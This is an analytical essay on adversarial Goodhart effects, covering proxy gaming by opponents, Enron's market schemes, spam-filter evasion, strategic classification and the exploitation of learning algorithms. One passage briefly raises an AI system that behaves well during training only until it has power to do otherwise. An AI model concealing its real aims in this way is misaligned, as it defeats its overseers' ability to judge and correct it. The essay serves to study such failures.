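# Adversarial Goodhart effects among competing agents: does rivalry correct bad measures or corrupt them further?

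## Goodhart's law and what changes when an opponent is involved

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people try to control things with it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he argued that a statistical regularity in the economy tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control. The most quoted version came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a hospital that tries to shorten its average stay may send patients home too early, causing more emergency readmissions.

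In an adversarial Goodhart effect, a measure breaks down because another agent with different goals acts on it or on the choices it drives, whereas nobody in the hospital is trying to wreck the statistic. Spammers build pages to rank well under a search engine's formula, fraudsters shape their transactions to look ordinary to a detector, and game players look for positions that an opponent's program misjudges. Whether competition improves measures or makes them worse is an open question. Exploitation hurts whoever relies on a bad measure, so competition might drive bad measures out. It might also reward the best cheats and leave everyone with worse measures than before.

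### Goals, proxies and the four variants

A *goal* is what an agent (a person, a firm, a piece of software) or its designer wants. A *proxy*, or metric, is the measurable quantity that the agent optimizes instead, usually because nobody can measure the goal directly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a *Goodhart effect* as a collapse in the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy that is caused by optimization. In the paper's formal model, a regulator faces a set of possible states of the world, each with a goal value G that the regulator cannot see and a metric value M that it can. The regulator permits only the states whose M is above a threshold it sets. A higher threshold means harder optimization, and the concern is what happens to G as the threshold rises.

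The taxonomy in that paper began as a forum post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) the examples come from basketball, where height is a fair but imperfect proxy for ability:

- Regressional: choosing by the proxy also means choosing for the error in the proxy, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than his height suggests.
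- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the old relationship may no longer hold, and Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: acting on the proxy may leave the goal untouched, as when someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.

The adversarial variant adds a second agent. In Garrabrant's formulation, optimizing a proxy gives adversaries an incentive to tie their own goals to it, which destroys its tie to the optimizer's goal. His model assumes that the two parties depend on common resources, so more of what one wants tends to mean less of what the other wants. An adversary that knows the proxy therefore benefits from making the high-scoring states the ones it prefers, and they stop being the ones the optimizer prefers. For instance, aspiring NBA players who know that scouts look for height might lie about theirs. Listed height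 then carries less information, although the link between real height and ability is unchanged.

An adversary of this kind needs to know the proxy, which is why Garrabrant mentions secrecy as a partial defence. It also needs a little control over the states that the optimizer will choose among. A hard optimizer picks only from the states that score highest on the proxy, and an adversary can tamper with a few extreme states far more easily than with all of them, so adversarial effects often work through extremal ones. Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law. This seems right for monetary policy, where the regularities come from the behaviour of banks and firms, which can respond to a rule. He also applies the mechanism to an AI system that behaves well for as long as it lacks the power to do otherwise. By selecting for good behaviour in training,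 the people training it also select for the system's real aims.

### Campbell's law and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant in two, according to whether the regulator is trying to steer the other agent by incentives.

The paper uses the term *adversarial misalignment* for the case where the regulator offers the agent no incentives. The agent has its own goals, knows that the regulator will later select on a metric, and does some selecting of its own beforehand. The paper connects this with Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell probably stated the idea before Goodhart. The agent may exaggerate the noise in the metric, push the system into an extreme region, or change its causal structure.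 It benefits because the regulator's decision, once the metric has gone wrong, happens to serve the agent's goals.

In a *cobra effect*, the regulator does give the agent an incentive. The name comes from a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Formally, the regulator adds its own metric, M, to the agent's existing goal. In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent then finds a cause of M that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant, such as breeding, and increases it. In a *non-causal* one, the agent only selects hard on M, which is enough to worsen the ordinary regressional or extremal errors. An example would be a school that receives money for its average test score and raises that average by admitting only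 high scorers, without anyone learning more.

AI Safety Book's *How can the use of inaccurate proxies lead AI systems to cause harm?* tells a similar story from Hanoi, where a bounty on rat tails led people to cut off tails and the number of rats grew. Both stories are better as illustrations than as evidence, but they show a practical difference from Campbell's law. A regulator can end a cobra effect by withdrawing the bounty, whereas Campbell's law involves no bounty, and the opponent keeps profiting as long as the metric drives decisions.

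### Two worked examples

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends these ideas to any two agents, whether or not one of them is a regulator. The *opponent* O exploits the proxy used by the *victim* V. Each agent has a goal (G_V or G_O) and a metric (M_V or M_O). Two of his toy models show how differently an opponent can operate.

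In the first case, noise, the victim must choose one of ten options whose true values follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The victim sees only a score for each option, equal to the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and picks the highest. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.539, so without noise the chosen option's true value would average 1.539. With noise, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1+σ²), and the winning score averages 1.539·√(1+σ²). On average, only a fraction 1/(1+σ²) of any score reflects true value, so the winner's expected true value is 1.539/√(1+σ²).

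Suppose an opponent can raise σ from 0.5 to 2. The winning score rises from about 1.72 to 3.44, while the winner's true value falls from about 1.38 to 0.69. A victim that watched only its own metric would conclude that things had improved a lot.

A victim that knew σ could correct the estimate by dividing 3.44 by 5 to get 0.69, but this would not improve its choice, because dividing every score by 5 leaves their order unchanged. Knowing σ can improve the choice when the noise varies between options, as Manheim's model allows. An option that scores 2 with σ = 0.5 has an expected true value of 1.6, while one that scores 3 with σ = 2 has an expected true value of 0.6. A victim that ignores the difference in noise takes the worse option, and an opponent can win by steering it toward noisy options. Independent noise can at worst reduce the victim to choosing at random, with an expected value of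 0. To push the expected value below 0, the opponent would have to make bad options score better than good ones.

The other model, which Manheim adapts from the Campbell's law case in the earlier paper, involves hijacking:

M_V = G_V + X  and  M_O = G_O · X

Here X is an irrelevant quantity that affects the victim's metric. Let G_V, X and G_O each be +1 or −1 independently and with equal chance, giving eight equally likely states. The opponent chooses its metric after seeing the victim's, but it moves first and discards every state in which G_O·X is −1.

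| G_V | X | G_O | Victim's score M_V | Opponent's score M_O | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | yes |

In the four states that remain, G_O is +1 twice and −1 twice. The opponent has gained nothing so far, and an observer who studied its behaviour in isolation might well find it pointless. Then the victim picks the top score. Only one surviving state scores 2, and in that state G_O is +1. The opponent gets its way every time, where without the filter it would have done so half the time. Manheim calls the opponent's metric "purely parasitic", because it serves the opponent only through the victim's later choice. (He describes M_O and G_O as uncorrelated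 over the full set of states whenever X is normally distributed. With G_O and X independent, that is true only if X averages zero, as it does here.)

In the toy case, the victim loses some control but no value, because G_V is +1 in the winning state, just as it would have been without an opponent. Harm requires something more, such as added noise, as in the first example, or a conflict of goals. If G_O = −G_V and the opponent applies the same filter, only states in which G_V and X have opposite signs remain. The victim's score is exactly 0 in all of them, so the metric gives the victim no information, and expected G_V drops from +1 to 0. The case for harm therefore depends heavily on Garrabrant's assumption about common resources. Without it, an opponent that hijacks a proxy may be only a free rider that does the victim no harm.

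### Five ways for several agents to fail

Manheim's paper lists five failure modes for systems with several agents. Two of them require no ill will.

*Accidental steering* occurs when agents jointly alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not foresee. In one of Manheim's models, each agent increases its own variable, and everyone benefits until the total, which no agent can see, passes a threshold. After that, everyone loses. Fishing fleets in separate regions, each watching only its local catch, could collapse a shared fish stock this way. A *coordination failure* occurs when agents clash despite having compatible goals. If they bid for a fixed resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids, doubling every bid changes nobody's share but leaves everyone with less money to put the resource to use. Manheim's example is scientists who write grant applications when they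 could be doing science.

His example of accidental steering is a pricing episode on Amazon. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how his laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology text, and found two new copies priced at more than a million dollars each. He watched the prices for over a week. Once a day, one seller set its price to 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other seller raised its own to 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. Together, the two changes multiplied the prices by about 1.268, an increase of nearly 27 per cent per round. At that rate, a $135 book would take about 51 days to reach the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day one price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed.

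Each rule is sensible enough on its own. Retailers often undercut a competitor by a fraction, and Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in. Both rules used the other seller's price as a proxy for what the book was worth, and neither included a check that the resulting price was reasonable. No one was exploiting anyone, but an accidental failure gives people an opportunity to exploit it once they notice it. Eisen admits that he and his friends at once began to think about how to profit from sellers whose prices they could predict to five significant digits, and Manheim cites readers of the post who suggested tricking such algorithms into giving discounts.

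The other three modes involve an opponent that intends to exploit the victim. In *adversarial optimization*, the opponent uses a better model of the victim to find cases that the victim handles badly. Both worked examples are of this kind, as are chess engines that choose the openings in which an opponent is weakest and adversarial policies that researchers train to beat one particular program. *Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews or stock exchange orders that a trader posts and quickly cancels, or hiding true evidence. In *goal co-option*, a cruder method, the opponent gets into the system that the victim runs on, or one it relies on, and rewrites the victim's reward function, training labels or output.

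Manheim's main real-world example of deliberate exploitation is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Some electricity grids set prices by running an optimization program with known criteria. An owner of power lines or plants can plan its operations around those criteria, for instance by timing maintenance to shift prices in its favor. Manheim writes that Enron did this "legally".

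The official record does not support that word. FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), the US energy regulator's staff report on the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, found that many trading strategies used by Enron and other companies violated anti-gaming provisions in their tariffs. JURIST's *Ex-Enron executives sentenced to probation for electricity market manipulation* (2007) reports that the former head of Enron's West Coast power trading pleaded guilty to submitting false data to California's electricity operators. The FERC staff left the physical withholding of generation to a separate inquiry, so their report neither confirms nor refutes Manheim's account of maintenance schedules.

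The record does contain an example that is arguably cleaner than his. California paid companies for relieving congestion on its transmission lines. Enron's traders devised a scheme they called "Death Star", which the grid operator, California ISO, classes as a "circular schedule", a chain of energy schedules that appeared as an import and an export through its area. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawyer says he warned Enron officials* quotes a memo in which one of Enron's lawyers wrote that the company "gets paid for moving energy to relieve congestion without actually moving any energy". The goal was uncongested lines and the proxy was scheduled flow, which Enron supplied without relieving any congestion.

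Traders also falsified the data behind natural gas price indices. Trade publications compiled these indices from what companies told them, and five major trading companies admitted to FERC that their employees had falsified reports. Gas prices fed into the clearing price for electricity, so a false gas report could also raise electricity prices. Enron made more than $3 million from one manipulation that moved the physical price of gas by only about $0.10 per million British thermal units, because it held a large financial position that depended on that price.

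The FERC staff name supply shortfalls and a badly designed market as the root causes of the crisis, and conclude that attempts at manipulation would have failed without the underlying dysfunction. In other words, the opponents widened a gap between proxy and goal that already existed. The false reporting also went on openly among competing companies, and some traders assumed that the publications could weed out the fictional trades. Competition alone did not keep that index accurate, although one badly run market during a shortage is not much to generalise from.

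### Is "adversarial" a proper category?

Some early readers doubted that the fourth variant belongs with the other three. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the taxonomy defines it in terms of agents but defines regressional and extremal effects statistically. Categories defined in different ways may overlap or leave gaps, and it is hard to prove that they do neither. The critic also argues that regressional Goodhart is not an example of Goodhart's law, because an imperfect proxy that gets no worse has not ceased to be a good measure.

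The critic later softened on two of these points, agreeing that adversarial Goodhart is worth having as a category, though still "extremely broad", and that a mixture of definitions may be the best anyone can do. In a reply below the post, Manheim conceded that the adversarial case had been less clear than the others and needed work. His main answer was that all multi-agent failures *are* single-agent failure modes, caused by misaligned goals or failures of coordination.

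That answer seems right, if incomplete. The three statistical variants describe how the link between proxy and goal breaks, while "adversarial" describes who breaks it, so the noise example can be both regressional and adversarial. The example also answers the critic's complaint about regressional effects. The proxy gets no worse as a guide while σ is fixed, but when an opponent raises σ from 0.5 to 2, the share of any score that reflects true value drops from 0.8 to 0.2, so the measure does deteriorate under pressure. The breadth of the adversarial category is a smaller problem now that Manheim has subdivided it.

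He cannot claim that his five modes divide the cases cleanly. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, an earlier draft of the list, he was unsure whether the modes covered every case or overlapped, and he classed the Campbell's law case as goal co-option. In the published paper, he classes it as adversarial optimization. This change suggests that the borders between modes are a matter of convenience. He calls the published list "conceptually complete" but allows that interactions among more than two parties may need further classes, which is a sizeable exception when the subject is competition among many agents.

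The stronger reason for keeping the adversarial category is practical. Unlike ordinary measurement error, an opponent reacts when somebody improves the measurement.

### Best responses and two hypotheses about rivalry

Game theory calls that reaction a *best response*, meaning the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. Suppose the opponent in the noise example wants the victim to do badly and can set σ anywhere from 0.5 to 2. Against a victim that always takes the top score, its best response is σ = 2. The victim's best response to σ = 2 is to keep taking the top score, because that is still worth 0.69 on average and a random pick is worth nothing. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so the victim has to find a better proxy to improve its result. If it could get a second score with independent noise of the same size and average the two,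 the expected value of its choice would rise to about 0.89. The opponent would then have reason to try to corrupt the second score.

A contest is *zero-sum* when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The noise example is zero-sum if G_O = −G_V, as in Manheim's model. The first hijacking example is not, since the opponent gains and the victim loses nothing. With more than two parties, it matters a great deal who is in the contest. Two players competing for the last place on a team are in a zero-sum contest with each other because only one can get in. If both add two inches to their listed height, their chances against each other stay the same, but the team, which is outside that contest, has less accurate information about their heights.

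There are two opposing hypotheses about how rivalry affects bad measures. The corrective hypothesis is that competition repairs them. An agent with an exploitable proxy suffers losses that show where the flaw is, and agents that fix their proxies replace those that don't. Rivals may also expose or cancel out one another's distortions. The corrosive hypothesis is that competition makes bad measures worse. Each repaired proxy becomes a new target, agents that would rather be honest must cheat to keep up with dishonest ones, and effort shifts from the goal to the score.

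Manheim gives some support to both the corrective and the corrosive hypothesis. He expects agents with more accurate models of their opponents to exploit simpler agents, which gives agents a reason to improve their own models. But he also expects more sophisticated systems to be more likely to cause multi-agent failures. He supports these expectations with toy models and anecdotes, not experiments. If the corrective hypothesis is right, a fresh opponent should find less and less to exploit as a long contest goes on, and high scores should become a better indicator of progress toward the goal. If the corrosive hypothesis is right, scores should keep rising while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses, and each repair should help only until opponents find the next weakness.

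## Models of one agent gaming another's measure

The formal literature on gaming mostly studies a simpler case than a contest among rivals, in which one agent, the victim, scores or sorts many people by a rule, and each of them can spend money or effort to change what the rule measures. A rule that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, is called a *classifier*. The main models make different assumptions about who moves first, how much each side knows about the other and whether everyone finds gaming equally easy, and much of what they imply about defence against gaming comes from those assumptions.

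### A spam filter that expects tampering

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents an early model in which a spammer tries to get past a naive Bayes email filter. The filter weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights in a message to get a score, and blocks the message if the score is above a limit. The spammer loses something for each change to a message and gains a fixed amount if the message gets through. The spammer finds the set of changes that brings the score under the limit with the smallest total loss, and makes them if that loss is less than the gain.

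The victim then responds with a new filter. For each incoming message, the filter computes which spam messages the spammer would have turned into that message, and adds up their probabilities to estimate how likely it is to be disguised spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were left unaltered. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The new filter missed 93 under the same attack, undoing it almost completely. The new filter did less well when the spammer could swap words for synonyms, missing 164 messages while the ordinary filter missed 408.

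The recovery depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's gains and losses, that the spammer believes the filter makes no allowance for tampering, and that the filter's designer believes the spammer follows the optimal plan exactly. An optimal spammer disguises every message for which the gain from doing so outweighs the loss, so the new filter treats mail that looks like plain, easily disguised spam as innocent. Dalvi and colleagues count this as a benefit because the filter blocks fewer legitimate messages by mistake. But a spammer who stopped disguising such messages would get them through.

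Something similar happened when the researchers let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. In the word-adding version, the filter's performance ended up alternating between two values. The spammer filled its messages with words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail, so the filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped those words, and a round later the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again.

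### Committing to a rule first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a victim that anticipates gaming from the start. The victim publishes its rule, and then the people it classifies respond. Game theorists call a contest with this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*. The first mover's best choice, given that the other side will play its best response, is part of a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. In Dalvi's model, by contrast, the spammer attacks a filter designed without attacks in mind, and the victim responds afterwards.

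Hardt and colleagues call the victim Jury and the person under judgement Contestant. Contestant starts with features x, and the correct verdict on x is h(x), either +1 or −1. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant can then change x into some other Δ(x) at a cost c(x, Δ(x)), which both sides know. The payoffs are:

Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

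Jury wants the right verdict on Contestant's original features x, so changing the features never changes which verdict is right. In the paper's example, a school admits children according to the number of books in their parents' home, which does predict success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. The game is not zero-sum, because both sides gain when a good student gets into a good school.

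Committing to a rule first helps the victim of gaming. Suppose a school wants to admit everyone with a true score of 10 or more. A place is worth 1 to each candidate and each faked point reduces their payoff by 0.5, so candidates will fake up to 2 points to get in, assuming they still fake when they would break even. If the school publishes a threshold of 10, it admits everyone with a true score of 8 or more. If it publishes a threshold of 12, it admits exactly those with true scores of at least 10, as it intended.

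However, qualified candidates with true scores between 10 and 12 must now fake a higher score or be rejected. A candidate at 11 pays 0.5 for a place that would have been free without gaming, and a candidate at 10 pays the place's whole value. Raising the threshold from 10 to 12 improves the school's accuracy but shifts the spending on faking from unqualified candidates between 8 and 10 to these qualified ones. If true scores are evenly spread, total spending stays the same.

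In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli and colleagues study what *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) calls the "social burden" of optimizing for accuracy. The later paper adds that Hu and colleagues showed how classifiers can burden some people more than others when they try to meet the classifiers' criteria.

Unequal costs also limit how accurate the school can be. Suppose half the candidates can fake 4 points and the other half only 2, and the school can't tell them apart. With true scores spread evenly from 0 to 20, the mistakes as a share of all candidates are:

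| Published threshold | Unqualified but admitted | Qualified but rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 0% |
| 12 | 5% | 0% |
| 13 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 14 | 0% | 5% |

No single threshold classifies every candidate correctly. Between 12 and 14, raising the threshold admits fewer unqualified candidates but rejects more qualified ones, namely those who are bad at faking.

Hardt and colleagues' main positive result covers *separable* costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. The cost of moving from x to y depends on one number for the starting point and one for the destination, as it does when parents with 50 books buy 50 more. A person's starting number then determines which destinations are within reach, so the victim only has to choose a threshold. For such costs, the paper gives a fast algorithm that learns a nearly optimal classifier from examples. In tests on review spam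 from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and incorrect cost assumptions.

For general costs, the paper proves that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve, are hard to find. No algorithm can find them in polynomial time unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. These are worst-case results, so good answers may still be possible in particular cases, but a victim may be unable to compute its best rule even when it knows every cost.

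### Why a victim should underweight gameable data

A school that admits or rejects applicants chooses only a threshold. Many victims of gaming instead set a quantity, such as the size of a loan or a position in a ranking, and must decide how strongly it should depend on the data. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) models a trade-off in this choice, where people manipulate the data more when decisions respond more to it, which makes the data less informative.

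A simple linear case shows the effect. Each person has a natural score η, which the victim wants to know, and a gaming ability γ, which it can't see and which is unrelated to η. The victim sees a score x and sets its decision to βx plus a constant. A larger β rewards each faked point more, so let a person with ability γ fake βγ points:

x = η + βγ

If everyone had the same γ, everyone would fake the same amount and the victim could subtract it. The damage comes from the differences between people. Let k be the variance of γ divided by the variance of η. A statistician who studied the data that people produce under β would find that the best weight for predicting η is 1/(1 + kβ²). At a *fixed point*, the victim uses exactly the weight that its own data recommend, so that β = 1/(1 + kβ²), or:

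1 − β = kβ³

A victim that commits in advance can do better. Its average squared error, as a multiple of the variance of η, is (1 − β)² + kβ⁴, and this is smallest when:

1 − β = 2kβ³

The extra factor of 2 means the best weight to commit to is always below the fixed point. With k = 9, the fixed point is about 0.40 and gives an error of 0.60, while the best commitment is 1/3 and gives an error of 0.56. A naive victim that learned from ungamed data would set β = 1 and get an error of 9, compared with an error of 1 from ignoring the data.

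The intuition is that at the fixed point β is already the best predictor, so lowering it slightly barely reduces accuracy. Lowering β also makes people game less, which removes some noise from the data and raises accuracy by more than was lost.

The promise is hard to keep. Once people have responded to a weight of 1/3, their scores contain less noise, and the victim is tempted to switch to 1/2, the best weight for predicting from those scores. If people expect the victim to give in, they game more, and the two sides end up back at the fixed point. In their slides, *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik list Google search, Amazon's product rankings and government targeting as cases where the designer may be able to commit. They contrast these with credit scores in lending and test scores in college admissions, where a competitive market settles on whatever allocation is best after the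 fact.

A lender that deliberately underweights a credit score would lose good borrowers to a rival that uses the score in full. Competition among the lenders being gamed can therefore keep them all at the worse fixed point instead of correcting the measure, even though each uses the data correctly from its own standpoint.

Refitting the rule to each new batch of gamed data is no substitute for committing to a rule. With k = 9, a victim that starts from β = 1 and keeps refitting never reaches the fixed point and eventually alternates between weights of about 0.87 and 0.13. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the same kind of alternation in a simulation with three behaviours. Each refitted rule performed well on the previous round's data but badly once people had responded to it.

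The advice to underweight does not apply when the people who find gaming easy also tend to be the people the victim wants, because gaming is then itself informative. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, give a simulated example in which manipulation improves even a naive rule's predictions. The case for underweighting therefore depends on which traits go along with gaming ability, and a victim can rarely observe that directly.

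### How an opponent exploits a victim that learns

So far the victim has needed to know people's costs. It can instead learn from experience. The standard guarantee for such a learner is stated in terms of *regret*, which is the total payoff it would have had from playing the best single action in every round, against the same opposing moves, minus its actual total. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks to zero over many rounds, whatever the opponent does.

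*Swap regret* is a stricter test. It looks separately at the rounds in which the learner chose each action, and asks how much the learner would have gained by replacing that action with another one in all of those rounds. In symbols, if the learner plays aₜ and the opponent plays bₜ in round t, and u is the learner's payoff:

Regret = max over actions a of Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Swap regret = max over replacement rules φ of Σₜ [u(φ(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

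A replacement rule φ assigns a substitute to every action. Always substituting the same action is one such rule, so swap regret is at least as large as ordinary regret.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an opponent can extract from a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the opponent's Stackelberg payoff, which is what the opponent would get by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond. (The opponent is the leader here, whereas the victim was the leader in Hardt's model.) Under mild assumptions, the opponent can always secure at least that much. If the learner has only two actions, the opponent can get no more. With more than two actions, the opponent can get more if the learner is *mean-based*, meaning roughly that it almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's.

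In a made-up game that illustrates this, the opponent sends traffic of type A or type B, and the victim chooses among three rules. Each cell gives the victim's payoff and then the opponent's.

| Victim's rule | Opponent sends A | Opponent sends B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to A | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Tuned to B | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Neutral | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The opponent wants to send B while the victim uses the neutral rule. If it commits to a fixed mixture, it must send A at least half the time, or the victim will prefer the rule tuned to B. The best average it can get this way is 0.

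The opponent can exploit a mean-based learner by sending A for 500 rounds and then B for 500. During the first half, the learner uses the rule tuned to A, whose total rises to 50 while the total for the rule tuned to B falls to −500. After the switch, the rule tuned to A loses its lead within 50 rounds, and the learner moves to the neutral rule, whose total is 0. The rule tuned to B is now the right one, but it needs the whole second half to make up its deficit. The learner therefore stays with the neutral rule for about 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each. The opponent averages 0.9 a round over all 1,000 rounds, compared with nothing under commitment.

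The learner finished with 0, and no single rule would have earned more over all 1,000 rounds, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. But its swap regret is 450, because the rule tuned to B would have earned 1 in every round where the learner chose the neutral rule. A learner with no swap regret could not have kept making that mistake. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent facing such a learner gets no more than its Stackelberg payoff.

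This protection is limited. The opponent still gets its Stackelberg payoff, which is high in some games. The theorem limits the opponent's gain, which limits the victim's loss only when the two are linked, as in a zero-sum game. Both kinds of regret compare the learner's actions only with others available to it, so a spam filter whose available rules are all bad can have no regret and still let most spam through.

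### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight believe theirs is the first test of a gaming-resistant rule on people who had a real incentive to game it. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they installed an app on the smartphones of 1,557 people. The app recorded over 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as calls, texts and battery charging. The design imitated the "digital credit" apps that lend to many Kenyans based on phone data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

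Each week every participant received a "challenge". In control weeks, people earned the same amount whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. Other weeks rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

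In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers used an ordinary rule for some participants and a gaming-resistant rule for others. They had fitted the ordinary rule to natural behaviour with LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only a few predictors, and the gaming-resistant rule to the behaviour they expected once people responded. Some participants learned only which trait the app predicted, while others saw the whole formula and had a calculator to try it out.

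The two formulas for income largely fit Frankel and Kartik's argument. The ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, while the resistant rule deducted 0.107. The reward for an outgoing call, which is harder to fake, fell only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

The main results pool all the challenges. They give the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid if it had known that person's true characteristics:

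| | Ordinary rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentives, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentives, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's forecast for disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |

When the formula was disclosed, the resistant rule's error was about 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's. Compared with the ordinary rule's error when the formula was secret, the error under disclosure was 23 per cent higher for the ordinary rule and 9.3 per cent higher for the resistant one. The resistant rule was $0.08 less accurate on natural behaviour, which seems worth accepting for anyone who has to publish a formula.

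Björkegren and colleagues' model correctly predicted that the resistant rule would win under disclosure, but it overstated the harm from gaming several times over. The predicted margin was $3.76, and the actual margin was $0.51. The forecast for the resistant rule was close, but the ordinary rule did far better than predicted. One possible reason is that the researchers capped payments, which limits the error that even extreme gaming can cause. People may also respond less to a formula with several parts than to a reward for one behaviour.

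The experiment was also a mild test of gaming. Phone data explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in income between participants, so neither rule had much accuracy to lose. The participants were ordinary phone users playing for a few dollars a week, whereas a professional fraudster has more to gain and more time to learn.

### Secrecy and randomization

The Kenyan results are reasonable evidence that secrecy works, at least in the short run. When people didn't know the rule, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, against 75.4 per cent when they could see it. The ordinary rule kept secret was also more accurate than the gaming-resistant rule made public.

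Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek object that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker knows the filter perfectly. They found efficient ways to reverse engineer linear classifiers and showed that these work on real spam data. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a Bloomberg story about a man who studied a digital lender for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Their experiment could hardly have detected an attack like this, because its secret challenges gave people little chance to experiment, and nobody who had seen the formula for one outcome later faced a secret challenge for the same outcome.

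Secrecy therefore delays gaming, but for less time when opponents have the resources to probe the measure. It also harms honest people, because they can't find out how decisions about them were made.

Randomization works differently, because the victim can announce it. Suppose everyone can fake 2 points, and the school declares that it will draw the threshold at random between 9 and 11 once the scores are in. Within that range, an extra point raises a candidate's chance of a place by one half. That gain is worth 0.5, which only offsets the 0.5 a candidate loses by faking the point. If people who would only break even stay honest, as Hardt and colleagues assume, nobody fakes. The school misjudges 2.5 per cent of candidates, because the random threshold admits some people just below 10 and rejects some just above. If half the candidates can fake 4 points, a draw between 8 and 12 removes all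 faking and misjudges 5 per cent of candidates. The best fixed thresholds do no better than 5 per cent, and they lead many candidates to fake and bear the loss.

The lottery helps, much as underweighting does, because each faked point gains a candidate less. It also requires the same kind of commitment from the school. Once honest scores have come in, the school could avoid all mistakes by applying a cut-off of 10 instead, but if candidates expect it to do that, they will fake points.

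A lottery is weak against anyone who can try again. A candidate with a true score of 8.5 has a 12.5 per cent chance of success in a single draw between 8 and 12, but a 74 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent draws. A school can limit applications to one a year, but a spam filter can't limit how often spammers try. Björkegren and colleagues also reject randomized rules because people should know how a decision-maker will evaluate them. Announcing the lottery meets part of this objection, since people know their odds, but the result would still be hard to explain to a qualified candidate who lost.

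### Moves that the victim never modelled

All these defences start from a list of what opponents can do and what it costs them. Moderate errors in the estimated costs seem tolerable. In one of the 2020 simulations, a resistant rule with correct costs had a squared error of about 1.9 under manipulation. When the researchers assumed costs twice as high as the real ones and ignored the links between behaviours, the error rose to about 10.8, compared with nearly 4,000 for the ordinary rule.

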